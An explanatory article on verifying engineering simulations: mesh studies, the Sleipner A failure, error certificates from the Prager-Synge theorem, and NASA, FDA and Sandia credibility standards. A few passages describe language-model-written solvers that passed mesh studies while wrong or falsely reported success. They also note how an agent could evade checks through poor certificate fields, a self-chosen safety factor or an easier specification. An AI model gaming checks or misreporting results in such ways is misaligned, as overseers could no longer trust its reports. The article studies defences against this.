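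If the same pipes all hang from the top tenth of the strap on the next bracket, the top cell of the ten-cell mesh contains the whole load. The mesh then gives a peak stress of 50 MPa, but the real stress is still 95 MPa. With a limit of 80 MPa, the unsafe bracket would pass, even though an experiment had apparently validated the mesh.

A mesh study of the original bracket would have prevented this, because its results extrapolate to 100 MPa, not the measured 95. The engineer would then have questioned the load because of the 5 MPa difference. The trick works only when someone accepts agreement with a measurement in place of a mesh study.

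### Sleipner A

A bad mesh can survive many reviews even when nobody is trying to deceive. The base of Sleipner A, the gas platform that sank in 1991, was a cluster of 24 concrete cells with 32 small triangular gaps, called tricells, between them. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater as the crew lowered the base into the fjord. A tricell wall had to withstand the full water pressure where there was no water on its other side.

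Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, reconstructs the design from internal reports and interviews with the engineers. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, was doing this kind of structural analysis itself for the first time on one of its platforms. Its engineers wanted thin walls, partly because, as Collins and colleagues explain, a base whose walls are too thick won't float. The tricell walls were too long for their thickness, so the engineers shortened them by filling in the sharp corners with concrete. In the computer model, this reduced the number of finite elements along each wall from six to four. Some tricell elements were also skewed, with angles 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle.

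The model was coarse because it covered the whole structure and, according to NAFEMS, the available computers could not handle a finer one. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) reports that the model had 23,000 elements. Statoil, which was to operate the platform, found that the computed shear forces in the area of the failure were 47% below the correct values. Wackers puts the shortfall at 43%.

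NAFEMS later reproduced an error of this size. In a mesh with similarly distorted elements, the shear was about 48% off at the point inside the element where the program calculates stress. In undistorted rectangular elements, the average shear across the wall was exact at that point. Shear in an evenly loaded wall rises in a straight line from zero at the middle to its maximum at the ends, so a line through two exact values gives the maximum. Barry adds in a student conference paper, *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (2013), that the designers extended a parabola to the end of the wall instead of a straight line.

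Wackers reports that an outside verifier, Veritec, worried that long, narrow elements would make the results inaccurate. Two consultants then examined every skewed element in the model and proposed changes to some, but the team decided that the skew in the tricells didn't matter. The team's handbook said that results were generally good for skew up to 45 degrees, and an earlier platform had used similar elements in another part of its structure. Wackers doesn't mention anyone solving the wall again on a finer mesh to see whether the shear changed.

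The reviewers also saw only part of the evidence. Statoil chose which documents Veritec would check. The printed analysis report showed graphs for only some details and loads, and many of the other results went as data files straight to the firm designing the reinforcement. Statoil's investigators later criticized the project for making few independent evaluations of the results.

Because the computed shear was too low, the wall lacked steel where it needed it. Collins and colleagues report that the stirrups, the thin bars that help concrete resist shear, stopped just below where the wall broke. The wall failed under the pressure of about 65 meters of water. It should have carried 70 meters safely and, with a safety factor of 1.5, shouldn't have broken before 105. A later computer analysis of the wall as built, using a better model of reinforced concrete, predicted failure at 62 meters. The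 builder also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, and *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Industriminne Draugen, 2018) reports that they confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

The mesh was only one cause. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, blamed the combination of an error in the finite element analysis and poorly anchored reinforcement. Statoil concluded that the design would have been unsound even with correct forces, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis.

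Still, the hand calculation mentioned earlier would at least have corrected the shear. The wall has the same support at both ends, so each end carries half the load. In NAFEMS's simplified version, the wall is 5 meters long and the pressure of 65 meters of seawater is about 0.65 MPa, so each end carries about 1.6 million newtons per meter of the wall's height. The calculation uses no mesh, so mesh errors can't affect it.

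The engineers went back to the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier to design the replacement, because correcting the software would have taken too long. Collins and colleagues estimate that the delay was costing perhaps $1 million a day in lost gas production. The engineers had designed the entire structure and built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived.

Wackers argues that the original team made no error, because it broke no fixed rule and the flaw only became apparent after the sinking. This helps explain why so many reviewers accepted the mesh, but it is less convincing as a defense of the design. The 45-degree guideline applied to elements in general, while the reviewers needed to know whether this mesh gave the right shear at the end of this wall. They could have checked this with the hand calculation before construction began.

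### The inverse crime

A mesh's error can also go unnoticed in tests of methods for solving inverse problems, which involve working backward from measurements to their cause. Examples include making an image of the inside of the body from signals measured outside it, and estimating the weight of the pipes on a bracket from the stress at the bolt. To test such a method, researchers often choose a cause, simulate the measurements it would produce and see whether the method recovers it. Specialists call it an inverse crime to use the same discretization for the simulation and the recovery.

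Suppose an engineer assumes that the strap from the bracket example carries a weight of 10,000 newtons. Simulating the stress at the bolt with two cells gives 75 MPa instead of the true 100 MPa. The method being tested uses the same two-cell model to work backward from 75 MPa, and it recovers exactly 10,000 newtons. Using four cells for both steps changes the simulated stress to 87.5 MPa, but the method still recovers exactly 10,000 newtons. A mesh study of this test would show no error in the recovered weight on any mesh.

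On a real strap, the gauge would read 100 MPa, and the two-cell method would give a weight of 13,333 newtons, a third too high. The standard remedy is to generate the test data with a much finer mesh, a different numerical method or an exact solution. With fifty cells, the simulated stress is 99 MPa, from which the two-cell method calculates 13,200 newtons, so the test now reveals nearly the whole error.

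Researchers also add random noise to the simulated data, because inverse methods can greatly magnify small measurement errors. Suppose the engineer wants to know how the load varies along the strap and has displacement readings at points a distance h apart. With the strap's constants set to 1, the load is minus the second derivative of the displacement. Under the three-point formula used earlier, an error of size δ in each reading can shift the calculated load by as much as 4δ/h². Placing the readings ten times closer together makes this maximum shift a hundred times larger. With noise-free data from the same formula, the method would recover the load exactly at any spacing.

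## Can a result be checked without trusting the solver or mesh behind it?

For some equations it can. If a solver returns a second field along with its solution, a separate program can compute an upper bound on the error, whatever mesh or method the solver used. A mesh study can't do this, because it only compares a solver's results with one another. The bound comes from a theorem about elastic bodies that William Prager and John Synge published in 1947. Researchers began using it to estimate the error of computed solutions in 1983, according to *The Prager-Synge theorem in reconstruction based a posteriori error estimation* (2019).

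### A bound from two wrong answers

For example, suppose the strap fixed at both ends has its constants set to 1 and carries an evenly spread load of 1. Its displacement u satisfies −u″ = 1, with u = 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and its stress is u′. The exact solution is u = x(1 − x)/2, so the exact stress is 0.5 − x. The bound doesn't use this solution, but we can use it to see how good the bound is.

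Suppose a solver cuts the strap into two cells and returns a displacement v that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1/8 at the middle and falls back to 0 the same way, so its slope v′ is 0.25 on the left half and −0.25 on the right. The solver also returns a guess at the stress, q = 0.6 − x. Mathematicians call q a balanced flux because it falls by 1 per unit of length, exactly as the stress must to carry the load.

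The displacement v is zero at both ends, but the stress it implies doesn't balance the load. The flux q balances the load, but a strap stretched according to q would end 0.1 away from its second support. Only the exact solution meets both the end conditions and the load balance, so the distance between v′ and q limits the error in v′.

That distance is the square root of the average squared difference over the strap. For v′ and q, it is √0.0308 = 0.176. The true error of v′, measured the same way against 0.5 − x, is √0.0208 = 0.144.

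The bound holds for a simple reason. Let e = v − u be the error in the displacement and d = u′ − q the error in the guessed stress, so that v′ − q = e′ + d. Squaring and averaging gives

mean of (v′ − q)² = mean of (e′)² + mean of d² + 2 × mean of (e′d)

Both u′ and q fall at the same rate, so d is constant, here −0.1. The last mean is therefore d times the change in e from one end of the strap to the other, and that change is zero because u and v are zero at both ends. The remaining terms have the form of Pythagoras' theorem, 0.0308 = 0.0208 + 0.0100. Since d² can't be negative, the distance from v′ to q is at least as large as the true error. In two or three dimensions d is no longer constant, but the last term still vanishes.

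The bound holds wherever v came from, as long as v is continuous and has the specified values at the ends, and q balances the load. If a bug had made the solver return 0.2 at the middle instead of 1/8, the true error would be 0.208 and the bound 0.231. If the solver had returned zero everywhere, the true error would be 0.289 and the bound 0.306. A poor choice of q loosens the bound but never makes it too small. With the original v, the bound is 1.51 for q = 2 − x and equals the true error for q = 0.5 − x.

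Here, a small estimate does imply a small true error on every mesh an agent can choose, but that error is an average over the whole strap. At the left end the exact stress is 0.5 and v′ is 0.25, so the peak stress is off by 0.25, which is more than the bound of 0.176. Other quantities of interest are easier to bound. For example, the same two fields bound the strap's mean displacement between 0.0625 (twice the mean of v minus the mean of (v′)²) and 0.0933 (the mean of q²). The true value is 0.0833.

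### Bad meshes and other quantities

Chouly, Duprez and colleagues (2026), in *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes*, tested bounds of this kind on meshes that most engineers would reject, some with cells squashed almost flat. It is usually impossible to construct a flux that balances a complicated load exactly at every point, so they balanced the load on average within each cell and added a computable correction. In 32 runs on a square, the bound ranged from 1.01 to 2.4 times the true error. The widely used estimators that smooth the computed gradients underestimated the error in all 32 runs, giving only 41% of the true error in the worst case. One flattened cell among about two thousand hardly changed the guaranteed bound.

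The team also solved a problem with no known exact solution, on a region shaped like the letter A. With 7,924 cells, they could guarantee that the error was at most 10.5% of the computed solution, both measured by energy.

To bound the error in a quantity of interest, Chouly and colleagues solve a second problem whose load acts only where they measure that quantity, then multiply the error bounds for the two problems. They tested this on the average of the solution over a small box. The resulting bound held in all eight runs and was 2.5 to 4.7 times the true error.

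The theorem behind their method requires v to match the specified boundary values exactly, but many programs match them only at mesh points and interpolate in between. The guarantee then no longer applies, and nothing in the output shows this.

### Specification, certificate and checker

*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, November 2026) turned the theorem into an automatic check on untrusted solvers. Pulsed field ablation is a heart treatment in which a catheter kills muscle cells with a strong electric field. In the main test problem, a metal electrode 1.25 millimeters in radius touches heart muscle under a layer of blood. The quantities of interest are the impedance (here, the electrical resistance between the electrode and the grounded boundary) and the field strength in the tissue. In the theorem, electric potential replaces displacement and current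 replaces stress.

The specification is about 220 lines of code that state the geometry, the conductivities and the boundary values. The solver chooses the mesh and returns a certificate, which is extra output that a separate program can use to compute a guaranteed bound on the error. The certificate here consists of a potential and a current. The solver has to store the current in a form that conserves charge exactly for any values it enters.

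The checker is about another 790 lines and never runs the solver. It first tests whether the potential has exactly the specified values on the electrode and the ground, and whether any current leaks through an insulating wall. In Dovelos's tests, changing a single boundary value by a billionth made a certificate fail. The electrode and the ground are each at one constant voltage, which the solver's polynomials can match exactly, so the interpolation gap doesn't arise. The checker then computes the bounds, with a margin on each number to cover rounding error. For a correct solver, it proved that the impedance lies between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms. A faster version takes 4–15% of the solver's running time.

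*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026), the companion paper, applies the same checker to solvers written by other people and by machines, and defines five verdicts. A run has "crashed" if it produces no valid output. It is "rejected" if its certificate breaks the specification, for example with a wrong boundary value. If the certificate passes, the checker computes an interval that must contain the true impedance and compares it with the impedance the solver reports. A reported value outside the interval is "refuted." A value inside it is "certified" if the interval is narrow enough to prove the value accurate to within 0.1%, and "unsupported" if not.

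The strap example illustrates the last three verdicts. The strap's mean displacement lies between 0.0625 and 0.0933, so a claim of 0.1 would be refuted. A claim of 0.0833 would be correct but unsupported, because the interval is too wide to prove it. The solver would need a better v and q to get that claim certified.

### Six wrong programs that converged

Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver and ran each version on three meshes. All five buggy versions converged and so passed a mesh study. The true impedance is 93.95 ohms.

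| Planted bug | Impedance reported (ohms) | Verdict | Interval from the checker (ohms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected | None |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode at the specified voltage | 390.9 | Rejected | None |
| Conductivities of blood and muscle swapped | 136.7 | Refuted | 88.62–93.98 |
| Geometric factor for a round electrode missing | 0.393 | Refuted | 40.34–93.98 |
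| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | Refuted | 93.90–93.98 |

The first bug is the hardest to notice because its result is only 0.2% from the correct value. The checker caught it because the potential along the top boundary wasn't zero, and the specification required it to be. Checking only whether the impedance had a plausible order of magnitude would have missed four of the five bugs.

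Examining the observed order of convergence more closely might not have helped. In the first paper, Dovelos tested the swapped conductivities and the missing geometric factor in a different solver, on meshes with very fine cells near the electrode's edges. Both wrong versions converged at an order of about 4, as did the correct one.

Language models wrote three further solvers from the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct 88-line program, the same one that Dovelos planted the bugs in, and the checker certified its impedance to within 0.1%. Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote the other two. One was 814 lines long and never solved the equations. It set the voltage on the electrode but left it out of the system it solved, so the potential dropped to zero within one cell. Its impedance was too small by a factor of about 1.5 million, but it changed smoothly from mesh to mesh and passed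 a mesh study. The checker found the claim unsupported. The second Qwen program crashed but returned the exit code for success, so an automated pipeline might have counted it as a completed run.

In all, a mesh study accepted six wrong programs, and the certificate accepted none. Dovelos points out that code verification would also have caught the Qwen program but, unlike a certificate, it doesn't check each run.

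These programs returned only a potential, so Dovelos used a separate program, the adapter, to construct a current for each one. The check doesn't depend on the adapter being correct either, but the adapter takes about as long to run as the solver. The adapter alone determines the upper end of the interval, so only the lower end tests the solver's potential. Even when the potential is zero away from the boundary, the upper end matches the true impedance to four decimals.

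When a solver supplies its own current, a mistake can affect both fields. This happened in the first paper with Dovelos's solver with swapped conductivities. Its interval ran from 88.6 to 220.9 ohms and contained its wrong claim of 136.8, so the verdict was "unsupported" instead of "refuted." An agent that controls the whole certificate can therefore avoid refutation by returning poor fields, but it can't get a wrong claim certified that way, because poor fields widen the interval. An evaluator who treats "not refuted" as a pass loses this protection.

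### Compared with a grid convergence index

Dovelos also compared certificates with the grid convergence index (GCI) on a correct solver, the finite element package FEniCSx. On meshes without extra refinement near the electrode's edges, the impedance converged at an observed order of 1.09. With a safety factor of 1.25, the GCI band ran from 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms and missed the true value by 0.0004 ohms. With a factor of 3, the band contained the true value. The certified interval contained it on every mesh.

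This is more a problem with careless use of the GCI than with the GCI itself. Under Roache's rule, the safety factor of 1.25 didn't apply here because the observed order didn't match the theoretical one. But someone has to apply that rule, and an agent that writes its own report may also choose the factor.

The difference was larger at the electrode's edge. In the first paper, Dovelos computed the field in a small ring of tissue there, using meshes that were uniform near the electrode. The results moved further apart with each refinement, so the GCI formula didn't apply. Using it anyway gave a band of ±0.33% that excluded the true value, which lies between 5,664 and 5,675 volts per centimeter. The certified interval, from 3,306 to 8,027, was too wide to be very useful, but its width showed that the mesh was inadequate.

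On well-designed meshes, the GCI gave much narrower error bands for the field at a particular place. For two such rings of tissue, the bands were about ±0.00001%, compared with ±0.3% and ±7% for the certified intervals. The certificate uses one error figure for the entire region, so it can't reflect greater accuracy in parts of the solution. Dovelos therefore recommends mesh studies for exploration and certificates for runs that support a decision.

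### Predictions from neural networks

Engineers increasingly replace solvers with learned surrogates, neural networks trained on solved cases to predict the solution of a new one almost instantly. A surrogate usually has no mesh to refine, so a mesh study doesn't apply. A common alternative is a conformal interval. To build one, the designer measures the network's errors on cases kept out of training and makes the interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. The same coverage is then guaranteed on average for new cases of the same kind.

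Dovelos trained two small networks to predict fields as mixtures of 6 or 12 patterns taken from solved cases. Their outputs had the right boundary values and conserved charge by construction, so each prediction came with a certified interval for the impedance. These intervals contained the true value in all 32 tests. They were at most 0.0021% wide within the training range and between 0.3% and 25% wide outside it, where the electrode had a different length or the conductivities a different ratio. By comparison, 90% conformal intervals covered the true value in 17 of 18 tests within the training range and 0 of 14 outside it.

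One of these networks also predicted the impedance directly. The checker refuted this prediction in every test, even within the training range, where it was off by 0.02–0.9%. The impedance computed from the same network's fields was far more accurate.

Neural operators, which are larger networks that predict a value at each mesh point, did much worse. In one test, one of them had a median error of 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt potential, yet its certified intervals were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance. Some mesh cells near the electrode's edges were only a nanometer wide, so an error of 0.1 millivolts across one of them creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per meter. The bounds were valid in all 20 tests, and their width was justified because the impedance computed from the predicted potential was 98–99% too low.

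Training the operator on the same kind of error that the certificate measures narrowed the intervals about tenfold. Forcing the original operator's output into a mixture of the 12 patterns narrowed them much more, to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance in the training range, but that is still too wide to be useful. Dovelos didn't tune these networks, so a better design might narrow the intervals further.

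In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) propagate upper and lower bounds through the network to get a result that covers every point of the region. A check at the mesh points alone can miss a difference between two inputs, as in the ripple example. Unlike Dovelos's checker, which needs only the output, their method needs access to the network's weights.

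### What the verdict depends on

An evaluator who uses a certificate does not have to trust the solver or its mesh, but still has to trust the specification and the checker. Dovelos notes that the checker certifies a wrong specification "as faithfully as a right one." For example, if an electrode's radius is in the wrong units, the certificate proves the answer to the wrong problem. An agent that writes its own specification could get a valid certificate for an easier problem than the one it was given.

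The checker could also contain mistakes. It uses the same rules as Dovelos's solver and the adapter to decide which mesh points lie on a boundary, so an error in those rules would affect all three. Claude Opus 5.5's program offers some reassurance, because it located the boundary points itself and its potential passed the exact test. Dovelos suggests formally verifying the checker to reduce this risk.

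The evidence so far comes from one author and one linear, steady problem with a round electrode. Dovelos acknowledges that five planted bugs and three programs written by language models are too few to estimate how often such solvers fail. None of the programs was built to deceive the checker. The theorem covers deliberately misleading output as well as accidental errors, but only if the checker implements it correctly.

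The certificate also can't show that the equations describe a real heart. At 1,000 volts, Dovelos proved that the zone of dead tissue is between 3.50 and 3.75 millimeters deep for a wide range of conductivities, assuming that a field of 700 volts per centimeter kills the tissue. Allowing that threshold to vary by 100 volts per centimeter either way widens the range to 3.25–4.25 millimeters. The real uncertainty is larger still, because a study that Dovelos cites found that matching the measured depths took thresholds of 270–500 volts per centimeter, while matching the widths took 790–1,000.

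### Nonlinear, time-dependent and turbulent problems

The bound from Pythagoras' theorem works for linear equations, but another form of it also covers some nonlinear ones. For the strap, the interval for the mean displacement is 0.0933 − 0.0625 = 0.0308 wide, which is the square of the 0.176 bound. The two ends come from a pair of energy problems, one for the displacement and one for the stress, whose optimal values are equal. *A Priori and A Posteriori Error Identities for Vectorial Problems* (2026) explains that this form also works for nonlinear problems as long as the two optimal values are still equal. *Exact a posteriori error control for variational problems via convex duality* (2024) extends it to problems whose energy has sharp kinks, though finding the second field can take a lot of computation.

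The energy has to be convex, which roughly means it has a single valley. This is true of a material whose conductivity rises with the field, but not of a thin column that can buckle left or right, because its energy has two valleys.

Some problems that change over time can also be checked this way. *Duality-Based A Posteriori Error Identities for Subgradient Flows* (Antil, Kaltenbach and Kirk, 2026) derives exact error formulas for heat flow, slow viscous flow and several other convex problems. The second field is harder to construct for these problems because it must satisfy a balance in time as well as space. *A posteriori error estimates and adaptivity for locally conservative methods* (Vohralík and Yousef, 2025) bounds the error in simulations of several fluids moving through porous rock. The bound holds at every time step and solver iteration, and it separates the error due to the mesh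 from the errors due to time steps and stopping the solver early. However, it neglects rounding, and the equations determine how the error is measured, which may not match what an engineer needs.

For nonlinear systems in general, guaranteed error bounds soon become too large to use. *Time-series machine-learning error models for approximate solutions to parameterized dynamical systems* (2019) explains that they grow exponentially with time and are often much larger than the actual error. A bound must cover the worst case, in which every step amplifies earlier errors as much as possible. If the maximum amplification is 10% per step, the bound on an initial error grows almost 14,000-fold in a hundred steps, even if most of the actual errors cancel.

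Fluid flow is especially difficult to check. *A posteriori error analysis for the Navier-Stokes equations with non-smooth data* (Armentano and Mendiluce, 2026) establishes error bounds for steady flow, but only if the data that drive the flow are small enough. For three-dimensional flows that change over time, even the exact solution may not stay finite. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, a point where the fluid becomes infinitely fast.

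Turbulence models, which replace the smallest eddies with an approximation, are sometimes called "certified" even when the certified error bound leaves out discretization error. The bound in *On a certified Smagorinsky reduced basis turbulence model* (2017) covers the difference between a fast, simplified model and a more detailed simulation on a given mesh, but not the detailed simulation's own discretization error. *Error estimates for the Smagorinsky turbulence model* (2021) compares computed and exact solutions of a turbulence model, and limits the exponential growth in its error estimate by treating large and small eddies separately. But the analysis relies on properties of the exact solution, which an evaluator can't get from a solver's output.

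Without a usable bound, evaluators have to rely on tests that a wrong result can pass. *PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) collects such tests for learned simulators of time-dependent problems. One compares a prediction made in a single step with a prediction for the same time made in two steps, and another checks whether mass is conserved. Shikhman tried both on a fake simulator that returned its starting state unchanged. On a problem where a substance drifts and spreads through a fluid, it scored zero error on both tests, although its prediction was off by 7.3%.

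## What do simulation credibility standards require, and of whom?

Credibility standards require engineers to verify their simulations, keep records and tell decision makers how far to trust the results. They mostly leave the choice of mesh to the analyst. An independent review raises a simulation's credibility score, but engineers can often comply without one.

### NASA's response to the Columbia accident

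In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an Apollo-era program. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues report in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that the foam was about 400 times larger than anything Crater had been validated for, and that the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's heat tiles were thick. But the engineers knew that it overestimated damage from small projectiles, so they concluded that the foam had not broken through. Mission managers never received a full account of these assumptions. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

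NASA then looked for a simulation standard to adopt and found that no federal agency had one. The professional societies' guides gave advice but set no requirements. NASA wrote its own standard and issued the first permanent version in 2008. Because the standard had to cover everything from airflow to radiation, it specified what engineers must do and report and left the methods to each discipline. Blattnig and colleagues explain that the aim was to give decision makers the information they need.

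The current version of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements. Engineers must verify and validate the simulation. Most of the other requirements are about recording information such as the intended use, assumptions, inputs, acceptance criteria, reasons for the set-up, and any warnings or error messages. The acceptance criteria must cover verification, but the standard only recommends recording an estimate of the discretization error. When engineers report a result, they must describe its uncertainty in numbers or words, or state clearly that they have no estimate.

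None of the requirements explicitly calls for a log of every run. In the earlier drag example, the records could leave out the last two of the five meshes and still look complete.

### What separates the levels

NASA also requires engineers to assess eleven aspects of their work, five for developing the simulation and six for using it. The standard illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 4. For verification, the levels are as follows:

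| Level | Verification practices | Errors that meet the project's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | Informal, with some documentation | None specified |
| 2 | Documented, covering all features | Most of the important ones |
| 3 | Rigorous, covering the complete model | All of the important ones |
| 4 | Reliable, covering the complete model | All |

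The standard doesn't define "rigorous" or "reliable," so whoever assigns the score has to decide what those words mean. The last column is clearer, but each project sets its own error limits. NASA also sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own thresholds, and engineers report any gaps between these and the levels they reached.

Technical reviews have a similar scale. An informal review by colleagues earns level 1, a formal internal review level 2 and an independent review level 3. For level 4, independent reviewers must also score the evidence themselves and reproduce the outcomes. NASA doesn't require a review, but engineers must record and report the findings of any that takes place.

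The process has one independent check. A NASA official called the delegated technical authority, whose funding doesn't come from the program, must approve any changes to the requirements and make sure that the acceptance criteria and the two assessments are appropriate. However, the standard doesn't require anyone outside the project to choose or rebuild the mesh. It describes the resolution of the discretization as a decision for developers and users.

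Even a level 4 review might miss a bad mesh. If reviewers repeated the earlier plate-with-a-hole study on the same three meshes, they would see the same convincing convergence, and their result would have the same 7.9% error.

### The bracket at low and high stakes

How strictly NASA applies the standard depends on two ratings from 1 to 5: how much the simulation influences a decision, and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. For example, the two-cell mesh of the hanging bracket from the first section gives a peak stress of 75 MPa, below the 80 MPa limit, but the true peak is 100 MPa.

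Suppose a designer uses the two-cell result to choose a strap for a prototype. Technicians will then hang the full weight from it in an empty workshop and measure the strain with gauges, which should reveal the simulation's error. The decision to approve the bracket will rest mainly on that test, so the simulation has minor influence, and a rejected prototype would waste only a little time and money. This combination falls in the green part of NASA's chart, where the designer doesn't have to follow the standard.

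Now suppose the bracket will hang above a hospital ward and nobody plans to test it. The simulation is the only evidence, and a failure could kill someone, so both ratings are 5. These ratings fall in the red part of the chart, where NASA expects full compliance. The engineer has to verify the result and compare it with a recorded acceptance criterion, such as an error of no more than 5% in the peak stress. A proper mesh study would show that the strap is overloaded.

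If the engineer skipped the mesh study, the report would have to carry a warning that no evidence showed the result met the criterion. A manager could still approve the bracket after reading that warning. The standard addresses the failure NASA found after the Columbia accident, which was that managers had made decisions without hearing about the weaknesses of the analysis.

### Model risk in medical devices

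ASME published V&V 40, its standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018. Like NASA's standard, it doesn't prescribe methods. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* describes it as a guide to how rigorous the checks need to be, with no step-by-step procedure for doing them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its guidance, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), on V&V 40. The agency explains that manufacturers often gave no clear reason to trust their models. The guidance makes recommendations and isn't legally binding.

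Both documents start from the specific question the simulation will help answer, such as whether an implant will crack under repeated loading. The manufacturer then assesses model risk, the possibility that the simulation will lead to a wrong decision and cause harm. In FDA's 2024 webinar of the same title, FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the two parts of this risk. The first, model influence, is high if the simulation is the only evidence and low if other evidence, such as animal tests, also helps answer the question. The second, decision consequence, ranges from a minor inconvenience for the patient to serious injury or death.

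The higher the risk, the more rigorous the checks should be. V&V 40 divides the checks into credibility factors, three of which concern solution verification: discretization error, numerical solver error and use error. Use error covers mistakes by the person running the simulation, such as a wrong input.

Each factor has a series of grades, but the manufacturer has a lot of freedom in setting them. *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling* notes that V&V 40 requires users to define the grades themselves. Pathmanathan said that FDA also lets them define their own factors, although it recommends some. The endpoint of solution verification is also open to interpretation. According to *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology*, it is complete when numerical errors are small enough not to corrupt the results.

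Planning ahead makes it harder to choose an easy standard after seeing the results. CMAC's *Stage 6* explains that, under V&V 40, manufacturers should judge their evidence against a plan made beforehand. FDA recommends that they show it the plan, including why the planned checks would be adequate, before carrying out the checks. But if the plan specifies only "a mesh study", the analyst can still choose the meshes later.

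### One bone plate, two levels of risk

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to two uses of the same model of a titanium plate that holds a broken rib together. In the first, a manufacturer wants to change the number of screw holes, and the simulation is the only evidence that the new plate performs as well as the old one. In the second, the manufacturer wants to sell plates in new pre-bent shapes, and physical tests provide most of the evidence. The model's influence is therefore high in the first use and medium in the second. The consequence is medium for both, because a broken plate could mean another operation.

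Park and Lee designed their checks for the riskier use and applied them to both. The only difference was how far the simulation could be from the experiment, which was 5% for the first use and 10% for the second. They used professional judgment to choose the grades for the three solution verification factors:

| Factor | Grade chosen | What the grade means |
|---|---|---|
| Discretization error | b, on a scale from a to c | The results looked stable in a mesh study, but nobody estimated the error |
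| Numerical solver error | c, on a scale from a to c | Changing the solver settings had a negligible effect |
| Use error | c, on a scale from a to d | Internal peer reviewers checked the key inputs and outputs |

A simulation can therefore be the only evidence for a change to an implant even if no one has estimated its discretization error and no outsider has checked its inputs. The FDA or another regulator may still ask for more.

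Park and Lee chose the mesh themselves, trying five cell sizes from 1 to 0.25 millimeters and settling on 0.3 to save computing time. Going from 0.4 to 0.3 millimeters changed the peak stress by 0.71%, and going from 0.3 to 0.25 changed it by 0.57% in the opposite direction. The changes are small, but they oscillate, so the usual error formulas don't apply. The cautious rule mentioned earlier, three times the largest difference, gives an error band of about 2% for the three finest meshes.

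Peak stress wasn't one of the five outputs that Park and Lee validated. The total force on the plate varied less between neighboring meshes, by at most 0.33%. But the simulation predicted that changing the number of holes would affect performance by less than 0.2%, which is smaller than that variation. The exact figure therefore means little, but the manufacturer only needs to know that the effect is small.

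The missing error estimate also affects the comparison with experiments. In one of Park and Lee's tests, an output passes if the simulation differs from the experiment by no more than the combined uncertainty in the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurements. They set the numerical uncertainty to zero, and three of the five outputs passed. If they had set it to 3%, all five would have passed. A worse mesh can therefore make this test easier to pass, as long as the engineer reports the added uncertainty honestly. It doesn't loosen their separate 5% limit, which all five outputs met.

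Park and Lee also tuned the model to the experiment. They tried several values for the friction between the plate and the rollers that bend it, and chose the one whose results they judged closest to the measurements. Across those values, one output ranged from 9% below its measured value to 12% above it. They then validated the model against the same measurements. Pathmanathan describes validation as a comparison with data independent of the data used to build the model, so the model's agreement with these measurements is weaker evidence than it appears.

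### Independence in the Sandia model

The third framework is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano published it in 2007. It scores each of six elements of a simulation from 0 to 3, based partly on peer review.

At level 0 of solution verification, the analysts rely on judgment alone. At level 1, they estimate numerical effects qualitatively and check their own inputs and outputs. Level 2 requires a numerical estimate for some of the quantities of interest, an independent check of the inputs and outputs, and some peer review. At level 3, numerical errors are small for all important quantities, other people have reproduced the important simulations, and the peer review is independent.

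The three frameworks divide the work in similar ways:

| | NASA | V&V 40 and FDA | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the mesh? | Developers and users | The manufacturer's analysts | The analysts |
| Who reviews the work? | Colleagues or outsiders, if there is a review | Often colleagues, then FDA staff for a submission | The analysts at level 1, other people at higher levels |
| What records of numerical error do they need? | Acceptance criteria and an uncertainty statement; an error estimate is recommended | A plan and a credibility report, both recommended by FDA | Evidence to support the score |
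| Is independence required? | No for technical reviews, which are scored; a separate authority oversees the criteria | No for internal checks, which are graded; FDA is itself independent | No, but the top levels depend on it |

### Shared meshes and blind comparisons

Some engineering communities go further and take choices away from the analyst. In the Drag Prediction Workshops of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), many teams compute the drag on the same aircraft. For the fifth workshop, in 2012, the organizers prepared six meshes of an airliner's wing and body, ranging from about 0.6 million to 138 million cells. They converted these into several types of mesh while keeping the points in the same places. Differences between teams on the same mesh then had to come from something other than the mesh, such as the solver or the turbulence model.

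Levy and colleagues reported in 2014 that the drag predictions varied less than at earlier workshops. But some simulations still showed a large area of separated flow where the wing meets the body that didn't appear in the wind tunnel tests. Shared meshes make results easier to compare, but they don't show which result is right. If the meshes are poor, every team may have the same error.

In a blind comparison, analysts choose their own mesh without seeing the measurements their results will be checked against. In an FDA study that Stewart and colleagues published in 2012, 28 groups simulated flow through a small nozzle with a narrow throat and a sudden expansion. Three laboratories had measured the flow in physical models, but the groups hadn't seen the measurements, so they couldn't adjust a mesh or a friction coefficient until their results matched. Their predictions varied widely, especially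 beyond the expansion.

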